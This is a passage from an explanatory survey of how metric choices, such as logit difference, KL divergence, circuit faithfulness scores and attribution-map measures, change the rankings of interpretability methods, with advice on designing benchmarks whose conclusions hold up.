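Suppose Paris and Rome are the only possible answers, and that patching heads A and B makes Paris more likely while patching head C makes it less likely. If d is the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome, the probability of Paris is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

| Run | Logit difference | Share of gap recovered | Probability of Paris | Change in probability | Fall in KL, in nats |
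|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −6 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A patched | −3 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 2.95 |
| Head B patched | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 5.29 |
| Head C patched | −9 | −0.25 | 0.0001 | −0.002 | −2.99 |
| Clean | 6 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.995 | 5.97 |

Heads A and C change the logit difference by the same amount in opposite directions. When measured by probability, A's effect looks small and C's almost disappears, because a probability of 0.0025 can't fall much further. Head B's effect is twice A's on logit difference but 11 times A's on probability.

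On a single prompt with two possible answers, probability and logit difference always rank the heads in the same order, but the rankings can differ when effects are averaged over prompts. Suppose head D raises the logit difference from −6 to −2 on one prompt, head E raises it from −1 to 1 on another, and neither has any other effect. Averaged over both prompts, D has the larger effect on logit difference (2 versus 1), but E has the larger effect on probability (0.23 versus 0.06).

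Logit difference depends only on the logits of the two answer tokens. If two names each have a probability of 10%, a head that adds 2 to both logits raises each probability to 32% without changing the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage when the question is how the model chooses between the names. It would be a disadvantage for someone asking why the model outputs a name at all.

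### Which heads each measure found in 2023

Zhang and Nanda compared the measures on GPT-2 small (2019). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task. It includes three "name mover" heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and head), which raise the correct name's logit, and two "negative name movers" (10.7 and 11.10), which lower it.

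Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. These are their results when they corrupted the prompts by replacing names:

| Names replaced | Measure | Helpful heads found | Harmful heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
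| Second "John" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| First "John" and "Mary" | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

The probability metric missed head 11.10 for the same reason that head C's effect almost disappears. Without the second "John", the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. A harmful head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as important, but 11.10 lowered it by only 0.022.

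The choice of names to replace mattered even more than the measure. With every measure, replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers. Each replacement removes different information, so each experiment traces a different part of the computation.

The measures also gave different results on how GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recalls facts. An earlier hypothesis was that recall happens at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with random noise, the last token's total effect was 1.74 times that of the subject's middle tokens measured by probability, but only 0.77 times measured by logit difference. The probability results therefore supported the hypothesis more strongly.

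Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference over probability and considered KL divergence a reasonable alternative. In later work, the choice has sometimes made little difference. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports similar results for logit difference and a form of KL divergence. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that maps of important components in Llama-3.1-8B were nearly identical for KL divergence and for a measure of similarity between internal vectors, though the maps were compared by eye and on one task.

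*Test, then Route* (2026) uses both logit difference and the rate at which patches change the model's answer. A change counts only if the two possible answers together have a probability of at least 30%, which excludes patches that merely disrupt the output.

### How far one circuit's score moved in 2024

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the published GPT-2 circuit for the John and Mary task in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with averages over similar prompts containing unrelated names.

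Replacing edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from one other prompt instead of an average, and when activations were replaced at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis, with specific edges and token positions, had a median score well above 100%.

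The order of averaging mattered too. The circuit's discoverers averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated one percentage. Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave much higher scores. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The discoverers' method divides the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25, which gives 89%. The per-prompt method averages 75% and 200%, which gives 138%.

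Some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) avoids a similar problem by marking a score invalid when the clean and corrupted results are almost equal.

Even the baseline accuracy can depend on what replaces the model's activations. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every component's activation with an average gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Using activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because those activations led the model to a wrong answer.

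In a small model built from a known program, one edge carried only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its activations with zeros erases the positions, so a circuit tested this way must include the edge. Activations from another prompt contain the same positions, so a circuit tested with them can omit it. Three discovery algorithms had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit because earlier researchers had defined that circuit using zeros, while the algorithms used activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit the way the algorithms did, all three recovered it perfectly.

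Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of replacement value helps define the task. They suggest replacing activations with zeros to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and with averages to find one that only chooses between names.

### The two scores of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare circuit discovery methods on the same models and tasks. With m as the average logit difference, a circuit's faithfulness is:

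f = (m of the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full model − m with everything replaced)

The benchmark measures f for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges and calculates two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR is suited to finding components that help the model perform a task, while CMD is suited to reproducing everything the model does, including the effects of components that lower its performance.

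A circuit's f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out harmful components such as the negative name movers. Suppose one method's circuits have an f of 1.5 at every size and another's have an f of 0.9. The first method has the better CPR, but the second has the better CMD (0.1 versus 0.5, where lower is better). If no circuit's f exceeds 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR, so the two scores rank the methods identically.

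Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both scores. On individual tasks, however, the two scores' rankings could be very different. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, using five methods that estimate the effects of patching from gradients. EAP methods score edges, NAP methods score neurons, and the IG versions use Integrated Gradients.

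| Method | CPR | Rank | CMD (lower is better) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1.87 | 1 | 0.33 | 5 |
| NAP | 1.69 | 2 | 0.32 | 4 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 3 | 0.14 | 3 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 4 | 0.09 | 1 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.79 | 5 | 0.13 | 2 |

The two metrics put 9 of the 10 pairs in opposite orders, partly because they were computed on different circuits. To compute CPR, Mueller and colleagues chose the components with the highest scores, but to compute CMD they chose those with the largest absolute scores, which can include harmful components. If both metrics had been computed on the same circuits, CMD would be at least CPR − 1. NAP-IG's CPR is 1.87, so its CMD would be at least 0.87, but its reported CMD is 0.33.

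*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying harmful components, because including them lowers f. This is a problem if the aim is to find every influential component, but less so if the aim is to match the full model, because a circuit with the harmful components but without the helpful ones they counteract matches it poorly.

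Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that different entries did best on CPR and on CMD in a competition using this benchmark. An average of four discovery methods did best on CPR, while an entry that filtered out edges with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD.

### Overshoot and circuit size in 2026

The choice between CPR and CMD still affected which method scored better in October 2026. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared their method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on 12 combinations of models and tasks from the benchmark. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance, but its average CMD was worse, at about 0.92 compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD for its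 method, which came first on three of five tasks, so readers cannot tell whether that lead would hold on CPR.

CPR and CMD also give little weight to small circuits, although circuits are meant to isolate a few components. Half of each score comes from circuits containing 50% to 100% of the edges. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose averaging on a logarithmic scale instead, with f capped at 1.

In an example from Qwen3-1.7B, one set of circuits works from the smallest sizes upward, while a second has no effect until it includes about 1% of the components, and then overshoots. The second set does better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and slightly better on CMD, where lower is better (0.05 to 0.06), but the first does better on the logarithmic score (0.76 to 0.59).

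### Effects shared with input attributions

The difference between order and size matters here, as it does for attribution maps, because two measures can rank the attention heads identically but differ on which effects are large enough to count.

The fill-in value also affects how reliably faithfulness scores identify the better circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that discovery methods had found in pretrained language models. They checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. When faithfulness was measured by KL divergence, the higher-scoring circuit was the worse match in 18.0% of pairs with fill-in values from other prompts, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. Changing the measure made less difference. With fill-in values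 from other prompts, the figure was 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for difference in probabilities.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of replacements from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to check the answers. Many of the errors were also small. With replacements from other prompts, the preferred circuit matched the full model's answers an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often than the alternative, depending on the discovery method, and each task had only 100 test prompts.

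Geng and colleagues then chose 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so the result shows that replacing signals can cause these errors but not how often it does.

Redundancy causes similar problems inside a model. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when patching disables the name mover heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the name movers alone had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they held later components at their original activations to keep them from compensating, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60.

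Tests that keep a circuit and tests that remove it can also favor different methods, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do for input features. Across 15 combinations of models and tasks, MAttr scored higher than JuntaLearner's default version in eight on faithfulness, which keeps the circuit, but JuntaLearner scored higher in 12 when the test removed the circuit. Much of this difference comes from how the two methods are trained. MAttr learns by replacing everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner learns by replacing the circuit itself.

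### Effects specific to internal components

Backup heads differ from redundant words in that disabling a head can change what later heads compute, while deleting a word leaves the other words in the input unchanged. Disabling a head can therefore create some of the behaviour that the test measures.

Removing a component can also damage the model's performance on unrelated tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues account for this by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on four of five tasks when only damage to the target task was counted. After the subtraction, its score was negative on three of the five, partly because it selected many of the same heads for different tasks.

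Another new choice is whether to test components or the connections between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits first by keeping only the selected connections, then by keeping every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, because it also kept many connections that the discovery method had excluded.

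Makou and colleagues also found that different circuits can perform the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text, using prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits contained different edges, but they generally worked on each other's prompts. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Comparing only the edges would have suggested that the models copy common and rare tokens in different ways.

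## Designing benchmarks whose conclusions hold across metrics

Many ranking reversals come from choices that nobody made on purpose, such as a program's default blur or fill-in value. Benchmark designers can't avoid these choices, but they can make them openly and before they know the results. Suppose a hospital wants an explanation method for a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions. A sound comparison would have five steps:

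1. State the claim and the use. The hospital may want a map of the area that changed the program's answer, which is a question of faithfulness, or an outline of the lesion, which is a question of human-likeness. A score for one says little about the other.
2. Choose metrics that ignore only the differences between maps that don't matter for the use. If the screen highlights only the top tenth of each map, the order of the values is enough. If it prints the values, the metric must also depend on their size.
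3. Fix the blur, the rescaling, the treatment of negative scores and the fill-in value. Each can change the ranking, so a metric with open settings is really several metrics. If the methods need tuning, give each the same amount, on images outside the test set.
4. Name the metrics and settings in a dated public document before seeing any results. Otherwise researchers can, even without meaning to, settle on the metric that suits their own method.
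5. Report every score, including the unfavourable ones, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the metric.

The fourth step matters because a method can easily win on some metric by luck. If three methods are equally good, each has a one-in-three chance of coming first on any one metric. With five independent metrics, a given method's chance of coming first on at least one is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but trying several settings for each raises it.

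### How much the settings can change

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings of a deletion test that would favour a chosen explanation method. They tried 18 combinations of patch size, fill-in value and rescaling, all based on common practice. These are their results for small chest X-rays, where lower scores are better:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
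|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method ranks first under settings chosen to favour it. On ImageNet, however, the plain gradient ranked first whichever method the researchers tried to favour, so choosing the settings does not always determine which method wins.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explanation methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes manipulation harder, but it treats all the settings as equally suitable. Averaging can also change the ranking. On ImageNet, the plain gradient came first with the usual settings but had the worst average rank.

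The choice of threshold can also change how methods rank. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions by how well the highlighted area overlapped the lesion. LIME ranked fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Aksoy recommends using the area under the curve of overlap across 19 thresholds. XRAI, which scores whole regions, ranks first on that measure.

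That removes the need to pick one threshold, but it gives every threshold equal weight. If the hospital's program always outlines the area above 0.7, the overlap at 0.7 is the more relevant score.

### Reading a score against chance and a ceiling

A raw score means little without two reference points: a chance baseline and a ceiling, such as the human ceiling. The normalised score places a map between them:

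normalised score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

The normalized score is 0 at chance and 1 at the ceiling. The formula also works when lower scores are better, because both differences then change sign.

Bylinskii and colleagues' MIT300 results show how much depends on the reference points:

| Map | CC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | 0 | 0.50 |
| Centred blob | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| One observer | 0.53 | 0.80 |
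| Unlimited observers (estimated) | 1.00 | 0.92 |

With the uniform map as chance and unlimited observers as the ceiling, one observer's normalised score is 53% on CC and 0.30/0.42 = 71% on AUC. With the centred blob as chance, it is 0.15/0.62 = 24% on CC and 0.02/0.14 = 14% on AUC. The observer therefore scores higher on AUC with the uniform baseline but higher on CC with the blob. The blob is the stricter baseline because beating it requires predicting where people look in a particular image.

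The ratio becomes misleading when chance and the ceiling are close together. If a benchmark uses the blob as chance and one observer as the ceiling, the gap on AUC is only 0.02, so a map scoring 0.79 gets 50% and one scoring 0.81 gets 150%. Because these scores are reported to only two decimal places, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03. On CC, where the gap is 0.15, a change of 0.01 moves the ratio by only 7 percentage points.

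The gap between the two reference points can be negative. On SIM, one observer scores 0.38 and the blob 0.45, so a map scoring 0.50 gets −71% and a better map scoring 0.60 gets −214%. The chest X-ray study in which a lung outline slightly outscored a radiologist would have the same problem. A benchmark should then report the raw score and both reference points without a ratio.

Normalising doesn't make scores from different metrics comparable either. On a scale where the uniform map scores 0% and unlimited observers score 100%, the same blob scores 38% on CC but 18% on SIM.

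Faithfulness metrics have no human score to use as a ceiling. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) applies the formula to explanations of networks that predict the decade of a temperature map, using the score of a random explanation as chance and the metric's perfect value as the ceiling. It may be impossible for any explanation to reach that value, especially if features interact.

The best explanation found by a search is a more realistic ceiling. In Zhou and Shah's results for film reviews, if random explanations are set to 0% and the best ones found by their search to 100%, occlusion scores 56% on comprehensiveness and 90% on sufficiency.

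### How certain a ranking is

A ranking looks the same whether the differences behind it are large or due to chance. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, simulated two contests with five algorithms and 50 test cases each. The algorithms' scores never overlapped in the first contest and all came from the same distribution in the second, yet both contests produced the same ranking. They also report that none of 83 real medical image analysis contests with results in journals had shown the uncertainty graphically.

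Their main remedy is the bootstrap. A program draws n images at random from a test set of n images, allowing repeats, and ranks the methods on that sample. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often each order occurs. If A, B, C occurs 620 times and B, A, C occurs 350 times, the data support ranking C last but don't settle the order of A and B.

The same samples give a confidence interval for the difference between two methods. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns against comparing the methods' separate intervals. Suppose two independent averages are 0.50 ± 0.04 and 0.56 ± 0.04. Their intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.06 ± 0.057, excludes zero. When both methods explain the same images, this interval is often narrower because a hard image tends to lower both scores.

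Benchmarks also need to correct for the number of comparisons. Seven methods form 21 pairs. If none of the pairs really differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 66%. Holm's procedure corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, then comparing the smallest with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the benchmark's conclusions draw on 11 metrics, the correction has to cover 11 × 21 = 231 comparisons.

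Aksoy did much of this for attribution methods, with 95% confidence intervals and Holm's correction over all 21 pairs of methods. XRAI's lead over LIME (0.184 to 0.141) was far too large to be chance. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, in third place, did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM, in fourth, and neither did the fifth-place method from the sixth. Wiesenfarth and colleagues point out that such a result doesn't show that the methods are equal, because there may be too few images to detect a difference.

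Aksoy's 21 tests used the combined score, so they don't cover LIME's narrow lead over XRAI at the 0.7 threshold (0.157 to 0.148). XRAI's lead on the 133 images with small lesions is also uncertain. XRAI scored 0.106 and a blurred version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.096, but XRAI's average has a standard error of about 0.008.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for 565 images and marks the methods that don't differ significantly from the best one on each metric. For a vision transformer, SmoothGrad's highest point fell on the object in 71% of images (67–74%), compared with 51% (47–55%) for Integrated Gradients and 36% (32–40%) for the plain gradient.

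Resampling images cannot show what would happen with another trained network. Aksoy used a single ResNet-18, so even a thousand times as many photographs would support a conclusion about only that network. A broader claim requires training several networks from different random starting weights. The program then draws networks at random, draws images for each, and ranks the methods on the result. This is feasible for small models, as Müller and colleagues' study of disagreement across networks shows. Training several of the largest models would take far too much compute, so researchers should name the model they tested when they state the claim.

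### Combining several metrics

Readers often want a single winner. A natural approach is to let each metric vote on every pair of methods, but this can fail with only three methods:

| Pair | Metric 1 (A, B, C) | Metric 2 (B, C, A) | Metric 3 (C, A, B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | C | C |

When models are compared by which one wins on most metrics, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, leaving no overall winner. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such cycles in a real benchmark of language models. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on at least two of three metrics: accuracy, response time and output length. When they searched over sets of three metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the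 benchmark's 57 subjects.

Cycles cannot occur if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the methods can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks methods lower the further they are from its own best point. For attribution maps, the line might run from sharp to smooth, with each metric giving its highest score to a certain amount of blur. No metric would then rank the middle one of any three methods last among them. In the example, each method comes last on one metric, so no such line exists.

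Average rank avoids cycles, but in the example all three methods tie with an average of 2. Adding a weak competitor can also reverse the order of two methods. On Gordienko and colleagues' history questions, adding Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Llama-2 was less accurate than both and slower than GPT-3.5, but it was faster than Claude, so only Claude lost a place in the speed ranking. They found similar changes in 44 of the 57 subjects.

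*What are the best systems?* (2022) treats ranking by summed ranks as a quick approximation to the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the metrics' rankings, totaled across all metrics. The consensus doesn't give a single ranking in the example either, because the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B tie.

Averaging normalised scores uses the size of the differences. Suppose the metrics give these scores:

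| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Method A wins with one set of reference points. But if different reference points turned the scores on metric 1 into 0.50, 0.49 and 0.42 for A, B and C, the averages would be 0.50, 0.497 and 0.54, and C would win. The metric with the widest spread has the most influence on the average, whether or not it is the most important. Klein and colleagues object to averaging scores partly because some metrics have no upper limit, so a few extreme scores can dominate. They instead report the average and standard deviation of each method's ranks, so readers can see how much the metrics disagree.

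Including near-duplicate metrics, such as CC and NSS, counts the same property twice. If someone adds a copy of metric 1 to the example, the average ranks become 1.75 for A, 2 for B and 2.25 for C, so the tie becomes a win for A with no new evidence. A simple fix is to average the ranks within each group of similar metrics and then average across the groups.

A more cautious option is to report only the orders on which every metric agrees. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) uses partial rankings of this general kind to compare optimisation programs. Neither duplicates nor an added competitor affects this approach. In the three-method example, it leaves all the methods unranked, which accurately describes the evidence.

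Requiring a conclusion to hold on every metric can also produce useful results. For the vision transformer in *Playing the network backward*, SmoothGrad beats Integrated Gradients, which beats the plain gradient, on all eight metrics, including removal tests and measures of stability. The main weakness of this requirement is that one faulty metric can block any conclusion, so a benchmark should first screen its metrics with meta-evaluation.

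### What checklists and toolkits cover

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 checklist has ten items for studies that use attribution maps. Under the checklist, studies should state the model and output being explained, how they define a feature, the reference input, how they treat signs, and any smoothing or thresholding. They should also report random seeds and uncertainty estimates, and include a randomisation test, at least one faithfulness metric and at least one stability metric.

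VXAI, a 2025 framework by Dembinsky and colleagues, is a catalogue for choosing metrics, sorted by the type of explanation they suit and by seven desirable properties, including fidelity, plausibility and efficiency. Quantus and OpenXAI are software toolkits that calculate metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues list 27 metrics in six categories for Quantus and 11 faithfulness and stability metrics for OpenXAI.

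| Resource | What it provides | Place of human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Sarpong and Commey's checklist | ten items to report | not required |
| VXAI | 41 groups of metrics | one of seven properties (plausibility) |
| Quantus | software for 27 metrics | indirect, through localisation metrics |
| OpenXAI | software for 11 metrics | not a category |

A study could follow Sarpong and Commey's checklist without comparing its maps with human data, whereas VXAI lists plausibility as a separate quality. Toolkits make it easier for different researchers to run the same calculation, but the researchers can still choose different settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that faithfulness metrics usually have at least three settings.

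The checklist would prevent many of the problems with undisclosed settings. But it has no items for naming metrics in advance, reporting a chance baseline or ceiling, or correcting for multiple comparisons. One of its model reports gives an insertion area of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients. Without the score of a random map on the same images, readers cannot tell whether 0.74 is good.

### One metric or many

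The case for using one metric is that when a benchmark has a definite use, only some properties matter, and a method shouldn't lose because it did badly on something its users don't need. Naming the metric in advance also leaves little room for picking a favourable result. Bylinskii and colleagues consider either NSS or CC sufficient for a benchmark like MIT300.

Klein and colleagues argue for using many metrics. Each metric captures only one view of faithfulness, so a study that uses one or two may favor a method just because it fits those views. Sarpong and Commey likewise advise against treating any single metric as authoritative. Several metrics may also suit an explanation's purpose, as Shanklin and colleagues found for credit denials. But adding metrics helps only if they are sound and measure different things.

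A workable compromise is to name one primary metric for the main claim and a few secondary metrics that test the claim in different ways. *Finding the right XAI method* comes close to this. It first identifies which properties the task requires, then calculates scores for those properties. If the secondary metrics agree with the primary one, the broader claim is safer. If they reverse the ranking, the conclusion should name the metric, as in "XRAI overlaps the lesion best across thresholds" instead of "XRAI gives the best explanations".

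This works less well for a public leaderboard, whose users have different purposes. A leaderboard for explanations could let readers sort by the metric they need, as the MIT/Tübingen benchmark does, without naming an overall winner.
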